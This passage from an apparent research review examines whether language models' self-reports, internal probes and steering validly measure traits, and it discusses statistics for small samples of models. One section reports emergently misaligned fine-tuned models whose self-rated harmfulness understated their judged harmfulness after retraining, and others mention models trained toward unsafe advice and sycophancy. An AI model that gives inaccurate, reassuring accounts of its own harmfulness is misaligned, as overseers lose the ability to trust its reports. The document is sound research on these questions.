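| 5 | (6, 5) | 7.6 | 4.2 |

The probe correlates perfectly with self-report here, but its score would have risen by 5 per step along any direction, even a meaningless one. The correlation only shows that self-report changes with the steering dose. If the researcher reads the probe at a later layer, the rise is no longer exactly 5 per step, but much of it still comes from the steering itself.

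*ContextEcho* used the probe score only to check that steering had worked, and measured behavior separately. The study examines how models change during long coding sessions. For example, a model that says in a new conversation that it has no favorite programming language may name Python after hours of work. After such a session, the researchers steered Qwen 3 32B along a direction from *The Assistant Axis* that represents the trained assistant persona. They tested doses of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, where a dose of 1 equaled the difference in probe score between the long session and a fresh start.

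The probe score rose with the dose, as the formula predicts, while a judge's rating of how much the answers sounded like the usual assistant fell by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 3. The two scores correlate at −.80, but across only four doses. If this is a rank correlation, four values in random order would produce one at least this strong a third of the time, counting both directions. The experiment also used a single layer and didn't check whether steering had damaged the text. The results are therefore weak evidence that steering made the behavior worse, but they show that the internal score can recover without the behavior recovering.

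A short reminder in the conversation, together with an example of the desired format, worked much better, restoring the judged behavior almost completely in nearly all the models tested. The researchers didn't measure whether it also changed the probe score. If the behavior recovered without any change in the score, the direction would be a poor measure of it.

### States that change during a conversation

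Martorell and Bianchi compared their probes with self-report without steering the model or giving it a persona. Eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. Sixty topics were everyday ones, such as repairing a faucet, and the other 40 were meant to bring out one end of a concept, such as having another application rejected.

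After every answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to rate, for example, "how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9." They scored each rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The original conversation continued without the question, so the ratings couldn't influence later turns.

The first probe reading was the average over the model's last answer before the question. The second was taken at the start of its reply to the question, where it produces the rating. The table shows how many standard deviations the rating rises when the probe score rises by one standard deviation, averaged over the eight models.

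| Concept | Probe before the question | Probe after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | .11 | .33 |
| Interest | .02 | .27 |
| Focus | .03 | .09 |
| Impulsivity | .03 | .09 |

In a simple regression, these slopes would equal correlations. Here they also adjust for turn number, because both scores drift during a conversation. Over ten turns, the ratings rose for all four concepts while the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell. Two scores that drift in opposite directions will correlate negatively even if they rise and fall together from one turn to the next. Without the adjustment, 11 of the 32 model-concept combinations showed a significant negative association and 7 showed a significant positive one.

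Even with the adjustment, the probe score before the question explained only 1.0% of the variance in ratings, compared with 8.4% for the score after it. The question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations relative to the same position after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the last answer moved it just as far. Probe scores at consecutive turns normally correlate at about .50, but the score after the question correlates at only about .12 with the score at the next turn of the original conversation. The rating therefore correlates most strongly with a state that the question has greatly changed.

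This agreement may also be partly trivial. The probe's second reading uses activations from which the model is about to produce the rating, so the probe may detect the coming digit. A test in Llama 3.2 3B gives better evidence about the model's state during the previous answer. Steering only the text before the question moved the probe score for that answer by 9 to 16 standard deviations, but changed the ratings of wellbeing, interest and impulsivity by at most 0.04 points. The focus rating changed more, by 0.81 points. Steering from the question onward produced 68–104% of the effect of steering the whole text. Most ratings in this model therefore hardly depended on the measured state during the previous answer.

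The weak association before the question could also mean that the probes are poor. Martorell and Bianchi first checked them by steering pairs of answers in opposite directions, and a judge picked the intended one in 63–97% of pairs, depending on the model and concept. In a second check, answers written under instructions such as "respond in the happiest way possible" got higher probe scores than answers under the opposite instruction in all 32 combinations. The second check largely repeats the contrast used to train the probes. The first is more independent, but it tests large artificial changes, so the probes might still miss small mood changes between ordinary turns.

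*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), a survey of evidence that models have states resembling wellbeing, lists the study as showing that self-report tracks probes, although it notes that the link is weak in Gemma 3. Self-report mainly tracks the probe reading taken after the question. The study is closer to evidence against self-report as a measure of a model's state before the question is asked.

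### Own probes and other probes

Campbell and Fiske's standard requires a happiness rating to agree more closely with the happiness probe than with the probes for other concepts. Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating with all four probes after the question. The rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with the 8 expected if the probes were randomly shuffled. In Llama 3.1 8B, the slope for the wellbeing rating was .77 on the interest probe and only .10 on the wellbeing probe.

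Overlap between the probes explains little of this. Ratings of different concepts correlated at .23 on average, while the probes after the question correlated at only .02. The ratings therefore share something that the probes don't, perhaps a preference for high or low digits.

Yet steering along a concept's own probe moved its rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. The average change between the negative and positive dose was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the concept. These results are compatible. Suppose that a standardized happiness rating $R$ depends on two uncorrelated probe scores, happiness $P_H$ and interest $P_I$, each with a variance of 1:

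$$R = 0.2\,P_H + 0.6\,P_I + e$$

Steering along the happiness direction raises the happiness rating, so the rating passes the steering test, which checks whether a state has any effect on its rating. But it fails the comparison between probes, which checks whether that state matters more to the rating than other states do. Across ordinary turns, the rating correlates at .20 with happiness and .60 with interest.

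Steering can also make a tiny effect visible. With a slope of .05, the probe explains only 0.25% of the variance in ordinary ratings, but steering that moves the probe by 12 standard deviations changes the rating by 0.6 standard deviations at the same slope.

There is limited evidence that the steering effect is specific to each concept's probe. In the two smallest Llama models, Martorell and Bianchi tried 20 random directions for each concept. The concept's own probe moved the rating more than any of these in only four of eight cases. They didn't steer ratings along other concepts' probes, so we don't know whether, for example, the interest probe would change happiness ratings more than the happiness probe does.

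### Passing states and lasting traits

Each case in this study is a turn in a conversation, so the associations show whether a model rates itself as happier on turns when its happiness probe scores higher. Psychologists distinguish such passing states from traits, since a calm person can be irritable on a bad day. Martorell and Bianchi standardized the probe scores within each model and gave each model its own baseline rating, so their results are within-model associations and do not show whether a model describes its usual mood correctly.

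Impulsivity is the concept most like a trait, but the study doesn't show whether models that are usually more impulsive rate themselves as more impulsive. That would require comparing usual probe scores across models. Averaging over 100 conversations could estimate each model's usual score well, but the scores would not be on the same scale.

### Why probe scores from different models share no scale

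Cadile's probes separated empathic texts from other texts almost perfectly in all three models, but the average score difference between the two kinds of text varied greatly from model to model. The table shows one of the best layers for each model.

| Model | Layer | Accuracy | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 12 | 100% | 5.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 | 100% | 12.34 |
| Dolphin-Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 96.7% | 0.70 |

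Qwen's difference is about 18 times Dolphin's, but this doesn't mean that Qwen distinguishes empathy 18 times as well. The difference also varies between layers of the same model, from 2.61 at layer 8 of Phi-3 to 35.75 at layer 24. Martorell and Bianchi had to adjust their steering doses for the same reason, using 1 to 16 in the Llama models, 20 to 100 in Qwen and 60 to 3,000 in Gemma.

To see why the raw numbers can't be compared, imagine a second model that stores exactly the same information as the first but rotates its activations, multiplies them by $c$ and adds a constant. Its probe score for any text is then

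$$s^{*} = c\,s + k$$

where $k$ depends on the constant. The two models rank all texts in the same order, but their average scores can differ by any amount without either being more empathic.

Real models differ in more than scale. Cadile compared how the three probes scored the 12 texts from Phi-3, and found almost no agreement for Qwen (−.06) or Dolphin (.18). He attributes this to each model having its own internal coordinates. But the models' activations have different lengths, so each model must have used its own probe, and a change of coordinates alone would not change the order of the texts. The probes may respond to different features of the text, or 12 texts may be too few to tell, since the 95% interval for Dolphin's correlation runs from about −.44 to .68.

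The usual solution is to subtract each model's mean score and divide by its standard deviation. This removes the arbitrary $c$ and $k$, but it also removes any real difference between models in the trait's average level or spread. Every model then has a mean of zero, so the correlation between models' average scores is undefined, just as it was when every case had the same self-rating. A model whose mood varies widely also gets the same standard deviation as one whose mood hardly changes.

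A researcher could instead place each model's average score $\bar{s}$ between two reference points:

$$p = \frac{\bar{s} - s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ are the model's average scores for examples of the two ends of the trait. The constants $c$ and $k$ cancel, and differences in the usual level remain. But the reference points have to represent the same trait levels in every model. Suppose two models both score 8 in ordinary conversation. One scores 0 and 10 under cautious and reckless personas, so its position is .80. The other plays the same personas more dramatically and scores −10 and 20, so its position is .60, even if its ordinary behavior is the same. Using the same written texts as references for every model would avoid differences in acting, though a model may represent text differently when reading it than when writing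 it.

Probe accuracy is easier to compare between models, but it measures how easily a probe can detect a concept, and a reckless model can represent caution clearly, just as a cautious one can. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), probe performance rose only from .964 to .989 between models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, while accuracy on forced-choice questions rose from .500 to .943. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found much larger differences in probe performance across 25 models, whose probes succeeded on 13.4% to 94.0% of the grammar datasets. Model size was the best predictor of success.

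### Internal measures compared across models

No published study appears to have correlated trait-probe scores with self-report or behavior across different models. The closest is a study by Hsu and colleagues, who had models predict students' answers to one questionnaire from their answers to another. They compared models on unitless quantities, which avoids the problem of scale. One was how closely the similarities between a model's trait directions matched the correlations between the same traits in people. Across 14 model versions, this match correlated at .68 (interval .19 to .87) with how strongly the model's answers exaggerated the human correlations. Adjusting for model size made almost no difference. The correlation was .90 among the seven post-trained models and .17 among the seven base models, but with so few models this difference was not statistically significant.

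They also trained probes to predict students' answers from a model's activations just before it replied. For each of nine models, they measured how strongly the predictions exaggerated the human correlations. The slopes ranged from 1.38 to 1.77 for the probes and from 0.52 to 1.53 for the models' own answers. A simulation showed that the fitting procedure can produce slopes of about 1.5 from noisy data even when the true slope is 1. After a rough correction for this, probe and behavioral slopes correlated at .88 across the models. The 95% confidence interval for that correlation would be about .52 to .97 if the nine models were independent, but they come from two families.

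These high correlations measure models' ability to infer one human trait from another. They don't show whether a model with a higher caution score acts more cautiously. To test that, a researcher could measure where each model's ordinary answers fall between cautious and reckless texts, using the same texts for every model, then correlate these positions with the models' self-ratings and card choices. As with steering, the sample would mostly be limited to open-weight models.

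## Fine-tuned variants with known trait levels

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects persist across conversations without steering or a persona prompt. A researcher can train copies of one model toward different levels of caution and check on new tasks that some copies act more cautiously than others. The researcher can then test whether the copies' self-reports or probe scores match these differences in behavior.

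The intended trait level of each fine-tuned copy is a standard independent of both self-report and behavior. If behavior follows the intended level but self-report doesn't, the questionnaire failed to detect a real difference. If neither follows it, the training failed, and the missing correlation isn't evidence about the questionnaire. A persona prompt can also assign a trait level, but the model reads that level just before it answers, whereas a copy trained only on examples of behavior does not.

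### Preferences drawn at random

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differ on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights $w_i$ at random between −100 and 100. The character prefers the option with the higher total

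$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the weights.

Each model then made 50 new choices per character, and a logistic regression estimated the weights it was using, called the learned weights. In separate conversations, the model reported how heavily it weighted each attribute. The table shows the correlations.

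| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights and target weights | .84 | .87 |
| Untrained model's reports and learned weights | .10 | −.01 |
| Trained model's reports and learned weights | .54 | .50 |
| The same, after training in accurate reporting | .74 | .75 |

The untrained models are a control for common sense. Most people like high ceilings, so a model might correctly report that it prefers them without knowing anything about its own choices. The random preference weights favor low ceilings just as often, but the training was imperfect, and some ordinary preferences could have survived in the choices. The near-zero correlations for the untrained models show that common sense explains little of the result.

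In studies of unaltered models, general knowledge of AI assistants can pass for self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had 12 models predict their own behavior in nine evaluations. When the models saw the exact test items, their predictions correlated with their behavior at .24. Their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" correlated with their own behavior just as well, at .28. General knowledge can't help a fine-tuned variant guess trait levels that were set at random.

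For the last row of the table, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. This training also improved reports about 100 new characters, for whom the models relied on their ordinary assumptions. The correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, calls this the most carefully controlled positive result in its field. But the correlation is across 500 attribute weights within one model. A correlation of .54 means GPT-4o tends to report higher weights for the attributes it weights more heavily. It doesn't show that models that describe themselves as more cautious than others also act more cautiously.

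Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have instilled accurate reports as a side effect, without the reports depending on whatever drives the model's choices. The target weights allow a partial test. GPT-4o's reports correlate with the learned weights at .54, and the learned weights correlate with the targets at .84. If the reports depend on the learned weights, including where these missed their targets, reports and targets should correlate at about .54 × .84 = .45. If reports and choices each reflect the targets separately, the correlation should be .54/.84 = .64. Errors in estimating the learned weights from only 50 choices would also push the correlation toward .64, so the test would need more choices per character.

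### The same choices with different self-reports

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Every size learned the choices well, with learned and target weights correlating at about .90. Accurate self-report began to return only in the 32-billion-parameter model. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended with negative correlations between reports and learned weights.

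Before training, all but the smallest model reported their weights more accurately than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that common sense guided both the choices and the reports. If so, this shared influence produced the agreement between them, and training on random weights removed that influence.

The team also compared two stages in the training of one 32-billion-parameter model:

| Training stage | Learned and target weights | Reports and learned weights |
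|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

A researcher who stopped at the earlier checkpoint would have confirmed that the training worked and concluded that self-report is poor. After more of the same training, the researcher would have reached the opposite conclusion with the same questions. A validity correlation across fine-tuned variants therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the questionnaire.

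The accuracy of self-reports also depends on which layers training can change. The 14-billion-parameter model has 40 layers, and its reports were inaccurate when training could change all of them but much more accurate when it could change only the first 10, 15 or 20. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the model's existing mechanisms for describing things can use a preference only if it is stored early enough. In a smaller test on two Gemma 4 models, strong self-report again appeared only in the larger one, though without the delay.

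### Models trained to take risks

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to make either risky or cautious choices, then asked them to describe themselves. A tendency toward risk or caution is closer to a trait in the usual sense than random weights for condos are. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a risk-trained model that describes its predisposition toward lotteries as "Risk-seeking."

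That paper presents the result as evidence of privileged access to the model's own internals. Plunkett and colleagues more cautiously allow that training on risky choices may simply also teach a model to call itself risk-seeking. The difference matters in practice because a self-description that formed alongside the behavior could stay the same when later training changes the behavior by a different method.

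In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the risky version with Gemma 2 9B. Their questions included "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and a request to rate risk predisposition from 0 to 100. All the trained model's answers matched its training. But every copy in this part of the study learned to take risks, so a model that always chose the word "risk" would also have scored 100%. Ruling this out requires copies trained to be cautious, which Betley and colleagues included.

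A single steering direction learned from the same training data also produced matching self-descriptions every time. This seems to conflict with the results of Kocielnik and colleagues, whose directions, derived from a model's own card choices, strongly changed its behavior but barely changed its questionnaire answers. The difference in methods could matter here, since Bozoukov and colleagues optimized a direction to produce risky answers to many written decisions, while Kocielnik and colleagues averaged activations over layouts of one card game. The card-game directions transferred poorly even to another game, so they may have captured a habit of play too narrow to affect a self-description.

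### Harmful models and their retrained copies

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) examined a wider range of levels in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Both are known to make models broadly harmful, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then retrained each copy on correct answers or secure code. This gave 15 models, including the originals.

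A judge model scored replies to prompts on subjects such as crime and stereotypes, and only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt counted toward the results. The tested models also rated themselves, for instance as harmless or harmful. The averages below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Models | Judged harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | .07 | .04 |
| Trained on wrong trivia answers | .71 | .62 |
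| Retrained on correct answers | .43 | .14 |
| Trained on insecure code | .39 | .36 |
| Retrained on secure code | .24 | .23 |

Across the 15 models, the two measures had a rank correlation of .79, far better agreement than Contreras found across unrelated models. Neither kind of training data contained self-descriptions.

Yet the trivia models show that a high correlation can hide large disagreements between self-ratings and behavior. Retraining undid about 83% of the rise in self-rated harmfulness but only 44% of the rise in judged harmfulness. Judged harmfulness fell from .80 to .18 in the full-size model, but only from an average of about .67 to .56 in the two smaller ones. A developer who asked the small retrained models about themselves would have received false reassurance. The behavioral score counts rare lapses heavily, and an overall self-rating might reasonably ignore them, but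 that was equally true before the retraining. The correlation across the five rows of the table is still .88 because the two measures agree closely for the original and most harmful models.

### When training changes more than the intended trait

The trivia models also show a problem with treating the intended trait level as known. Their training data contained factual errors, but the models became worse on all six dimensions that Vaugrante and colleagues asked about, including honesty, helpfulness and whether they should be trusted or feared.

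Such spillover undermines a validity correlation even when the researcher assigns the levels at random. If training copies to be reckless also made them dishonest, the two traits might correlate at .80 across copies. A questionnaire that measured dishonesty perfectly and recklessness not at all would then correlate at .80 with reckless behavior. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this by drawing the five weights independently. With broad traits, a researcher could train each copy on an independently chosen combination of levels, then check whether each measure responds most to its own trait.

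A trained tendency can also fail to spread as far as its name suggests. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the unsafe rate on the trained subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another. Across models and training settings, the rates approximately followed

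$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. It turns 50% into 0 and 98% into about 2.05. The slope $\beta$ shows how strongly changes on the trained subject carry over.

For models trained on medicine and tested on home repairs, the slope was .63 when training changed only the first three layers and .37 when it changed only the last three. If $\alpha$ were −0.5 in both cases, two copies that each gave unsafe medical advice 98% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 79% and 60% of the time, respectively, a difference that testing only on medicine would miss. Sycophancy, by contrast, spread almost completely to other subjects, whichever layers the researchers trained.

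Questionnaires usually cover conduct in general, so behavior on the training subject is a poor standard for judging their accuracy. If a copy fine-tuned on medicine describes itself as fairly safe, that description could be accurate for most subjects but not for medicine. Researchers have to measure behavior on subjects outside the training before they can call the result a trait level.

Changes to early layers helped both unsafe advice and accurate self-report to spread, possibly for the same reason. The training didn't cover self-descriptions either, and everything the model computes later can draw on what early layers store. This connection is speculative because the two studies used different models and tasks.

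Side effects can also appear in models that nobody meant to make less safe. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) compared 213 publicly available fine-tuned models with their base models on 1,523 safety prompts. Subtracting the base model's score isolates the change that came with fine-tuning. They also trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe these changes, and it worked to some extent on new models and new safety categories. Because the add-on learned from the behavioral scores, its descriptions are evidence about what a model can learn to report, but they don't show that ordinary self-reports are valid.

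### Measuring the change with a probe

Fine-tuned variants solve one problem that makes probe scores hard to compare between models. Copies of the same model start with the same internal coordinates, so a researcher can run the base model and a variant on the same texts and measure how far the average activations moved along a trait direction:

$$\Delta s = (\bar{h}_{\text{variant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{base}}) \cdot \hat{v}$$

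In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such directions by prompting a model to show or suppress a trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these directions predicted the personality shifts from narrow fine-tuning. Adding a direction also induced misalignment, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment.

Fine-tuned variants are a better test of a probe than new persona prompts, because their traits come from training rather than from instructions like those used to build the probe. But if training makes a model both more harmful and more sycophantic, shifts along the direction for one trait will also predict the other, so Campbell and Fiske's comparison between traits is needed here too.

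The comparison also depends on a direction keeping its meaning during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found trait directions informative across checkpoints and post-training stages for four traits, including sycophancy and humor, which offers some support. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the usual method couldn't extract one direction from a model, but the direction could be borrowed from a related fine-tuned variant. That study did not settle whether its wider map of how traits combine still holds after fine-tuning. A researcher could check by rebuilding the direction in each variant and comparing it with the original.

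### Training on one measure and testing on another

The strongest studies so far trained models on examples of behavior and then tested their self-reports. When the training data contain self-descriptions, self-reports may change without any change in behavior. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes 30 variants, most of them trained on statements about what the model is. The training changed the variants' stated preferences on topics such as modification and replication, but the study measured these preferences only through choices in hypothetical scenarios, so it is unknown whether the variants would also act differently.

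Training-target leakage occurs when a test resembles the training so closely that success is partly guaranteed. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) provides an unusually clear case. Its system converts five trait levels, each from 0 to 100, into inputs that make a model show that personality. The researchers trained the system on dialogues and on answers to two Big Five questionnaires, and they calculated those answers directly from the intended levels. They then tested it with two other questionnaires and in conversations.

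In each conversation, two copies with different random trait levels talked to each other, and judge models picked the one that showed more of a trait. Guessing would be right half the time. The table compares FATE-5 with PsychAdapter, an alternative trained on the same dialogues without the questionnaire answers.

| Base model | Intended level and new questionnaires, FATE-5 | The same, PsychAdapter | Correct picks in dialogue, FATE-5 | The same, PsychAdapter |
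|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | .99 | .67 | 75% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | .99 | .36 | 76% | 79% |
| OLMo 2 13B | .98 | .66 | 73% | 70% |

FATE-5 seems much better on questionnaires, but the two are about equal in dialogue. The new questionnaires contain items that were not in training, but the task is the same as in training: rating statements about oneself.

A correlation of .99 and an accuracy of 75% are hard to compare directly. If intended and perceived levels follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the chance of ranking two copies correctly is

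$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 75% then corresponds to a correlation of about .71, while a correlation of .99 would give an accuracy of 95%. The intended levels weren't normally distributed, and the questionnaire test changed one trait at a time, which makes a high correlation easier to get, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

Training on questionnaires also affected dialogue in this case. When Cho and colleagues removed the questionnaire answers from FATE-5's training, Llama's dialogue accuracy fell from 75% to 51%. Training on one measure can therefore change another even when there is leakage, but only the dialogue result shows whether it did.

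Training a model on accurate self-reports can also change the behavior it reports. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behavior, including how often they agreed with statements. All four became better at predicting this rate, but the training changed the rate, least in DeepSeek V4 Flash and most in Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers therefore have to measure behavior again after the training, or they may count a self-report as accurate when it describes how the model used to behave.

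### Replacing the persona with a trained variable

A researcher can also train one model to respond to an adjustable trait level, which avoids training a separate copy for each level. *Beyond Persona Prompting* did this in November 2026 with two small open-weight models. The model receives five numbers, one for each Big Five trait, instead of a written persona. A small trained network turns these numbers into inputs placed before the question, and also adjusts some of the model's later layers. The original weights stay the same.

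The researchers used factor analysis to compute five trait scores for each of 15,775 people from their questionnaire answers. They then fine-tuned the model to predict each person's answers to 30 items from those scores. To create simulated respondents, they drew new sets of scores with the same averages and correlations as the human scores. The new scores cover a more natural range than a handful of extreme personas would.

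They then compared the factors behind the simulated answers with those in human answers. A factor loading is the strength of the relation between an item and a factor. If $\lambda_j$ and $\lambda'_j$ are the loadings of item $j$ in people and in the simulation, their similarity is

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j \lambda'_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j^2 \,\sum_j \lambda_j'^2}}$$

Identical patterns give 1, and psychologists usually call .85 or more a fair match. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

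| Source of the trait levels | 20 withheld items | A different inventory |
|---|---|---|
| None | .28 | .23 |
| Written profile in the prompt | .46–.50 | .61–.63 |
| Trained variable | .84–.86 | .79–.80 |
| Two halves of the human sample | .99 | .98 |

The trained variable clearly does better than a written profile, but the comparison is partly circular. The human trait scores came from all 50 items in the inventory, including the withheld ones, and the simulation used the human correlations between traits as input. The researchers also used the withheld items to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

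For a test that didn't depend on those inputs, they gave the simulated respondents questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination. The relations between these scores and the Big Five resembled published human results, with an average match of .87, but a simple rule that desirable traits go together gave a match of .82 without any model. More convincingly, when all five traits were used together as predictors, conscientiousness was the strongest predictor of grit and extraversion the strongest predictor of leadership in all ten trained versions. The expected trait was the strongest predictor in only five versions for self-esteem and six for procrastination.

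Some general impression of desirability remained in the simulation. Openness correlated with grit at .37 in the simulation but only .08 in people who answered the same items. The correlations between conscientiousness and grit were almost equal, at .54 in the simulation and .56 in people.

All of these tests used questionnaires, so they don't show that the trained variable changes behavior. The natural next step is to have the same model play the card game at several hundred settings of the variable. Since no prompt would contain a word such as "careful," a correlation between self-rated conscientiousness and restrained play couldn't come from the model repeating the prompt.

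### The range of levels and the shared base model

Researchers who choose the trait levels also control how much those levels vary. Plunkett and colleagues drew weights from the whole scale. If GPT-4o's learned weights had varied half as much, with the same relation between learned and reported weights and the same error in the reports, the correlation of .54 would have fallen to about .31.

Training copies toward only two extremes can create a correlation, just as mixing base and post-trained models can. If half the copies are timid and half are reckless, and the group averages are four within-group standard deviations apart on both measures, the correlation across all copies would be .80 even if the measures were unrelated within each group. Training copies to several intermediate levels, and also reporting correlations over narrower ranges, would be more informative.

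Fine-tuned copies of one model share its response bias, which doesn't affect a correlation across them unless fine-tuning changes it. Across different models, response bias accounts for most of the variation in personality scores, so a questionnaire that ranks one model's copies perfectly could still rank different companies' models badly.

The result may not carry over even to another base model in the same family, as the Qwen3 results showed. Repeating the training on several base models and reporting a separate correlation for each would show how widely the result holds.

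## What small samples of models can show

Testing whether a questionnaire works for models in general requires many models, but most comparisons so far have used between ten and sixty. Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11, Contreras 25, and Meyer and colleagues 56. Correlations from so few models would be imprecise even if the models were unrelated, and many of them are related.

### How wide the interval is

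Suppose that a validity correlation has the true value $\rho$ across some large population of models. In a random sample of $n$ independent models, the observed correlation $r$ will differ from $\rho$ by chance. If the scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation of $r$ from sample to sample is about

$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

This depends on $\rho$, which the researcher doesn't know. The statistician Ronald Fisher therefore looked for a function $g(r)$ whose spread is the same for every $\rho$. A small deviation in $r$ changes $g(r)$ by $g'(\rho)$ times as much, so the spread is constant if $g'(\rho) = 1/(1-\rho^2)$. Integrating gives

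$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which is the transformation that Kocielnik and colleagues used to average correlations. The standard error of $z$ is about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, and $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ is more accurate in small samples. The 95% interval is therefore

$$z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

with both ends converted back to correlations.

For an observed correlation of .50, $z$ is 0.55. With ten models, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{7} = 0.38$, so the interval for $z$ runs from −0.19 to 1.29. Converted back to a correlation, the interval runs from −.19 to .86.

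| Models | 95% interval for an observed .50 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −.19 to .86 |
| 25 | .13 to .75 |
| 56 | .27 to .67 |

With ten models, a correlation of .50 is compatible with both no relation and a very strong one. With 25 models, the same correlation means the relation is probably positive, but the questionnaire could still be nearly useless for predicting behavior. With 56, the relation could still be either modest or strong.

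### Why the correlations that stand out are too high

Small samples also lead to overestimated correlations if researchers mainly report or discuss significant results. Suppose the true correlation is .20. With 25 models, an observed correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant at the 5% level, so every significant positive result is at least about twice the true value. The next table shows how the overestimate depends on the number of models.

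| Models | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of a significant result | Average of the significant positive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .63 | 8% | .72 |
| 25 | .40 | 16% | .48 |
| 56 | .26 | 31% | .34 |

With ten models, about one significant result in 13 would even have the wrong sign.

A single unusual model can also create a correlation. Take $n-1$ models whose scores on two measures are unrelated, and add one model that is $d$ standard deviations above the others' average on both. The correlation in the whole sample is then

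$$r = \frac{d^2}{n+d^2}$$

If two measures are otherwise uncorrelated, one model that scores four standard deviations above the rest on both would produce a correlation of .62 in a sample of ten models, .39 with 25 and .22 with 56. A weak model that always picks the highest number could easily be this far from the rest. Using ranks reduces this effect, because the unusual model can only be one place above the next. With 25 models, it would raise a rank correlation from zero to only about .12.

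In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, which might point to shared gaps in knowledge. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one model, Llama 3.2 1B. Without that model, only a smaller pattern remained.

### When a correlation stops moving

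Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, simulated samples that grew by one case at a time. They recorded the sample size after which the correlation stayed close to its true value. In their own questionnaire data, one correlation was .69 after 20 people and .26 after 274.

The table gives the number of cases at which 80% of simulated samples had become stable.

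| True correlation | Stays within .10 | Stays within .20 |
|---|---|---|
| .20 | 238 | 57 |
| .50 | 143 | 34 |
| .70 | 65 | 20 |

*At What Sample Size Do Correlations Stabilize?* concludes that samples should approach 250 in typical research and that there are few occasions to accept fewer than 150. The original code had a bug, which Schönbrodt later corrected in *corEvol*, published under the name nicebread. The code was supposed to measure distance from the true value in units of $z$, but it used plain correlations. The numbers above are right for plain correlations. In units of $z$, a sample needs about 260 cases to stay within 0.10 of the true value, whatever the true correlation is.

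Smaller studies can still be useful, because the recommendation of 250 is for estimating the size of a correlation. With 25 models, researchers can distinguish a correlation of .70 from zero, but not .30 from .50. They can also estimate the average correlation across traits. Contreras's intervals for single traits are wide, but the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings over all five traits was .09, with an interval from −.07 to .18. Twenty-five models were therefore enough to make a moderate average correlation unlikely.

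### Nine measures and 36 correlations

Campbell and Fiske's approach requires several traits and several methods, which produces many correlations. For example, a researcher who measures caution, sociability and honesty each by self-report, behavior and a probe has nine measures, with 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 correlations between them.

| Kind of correlation | Number |
|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods (validity correlations) | 9 |
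| Different traits, same method | 9 |
| Different traits, different methods | 18 |

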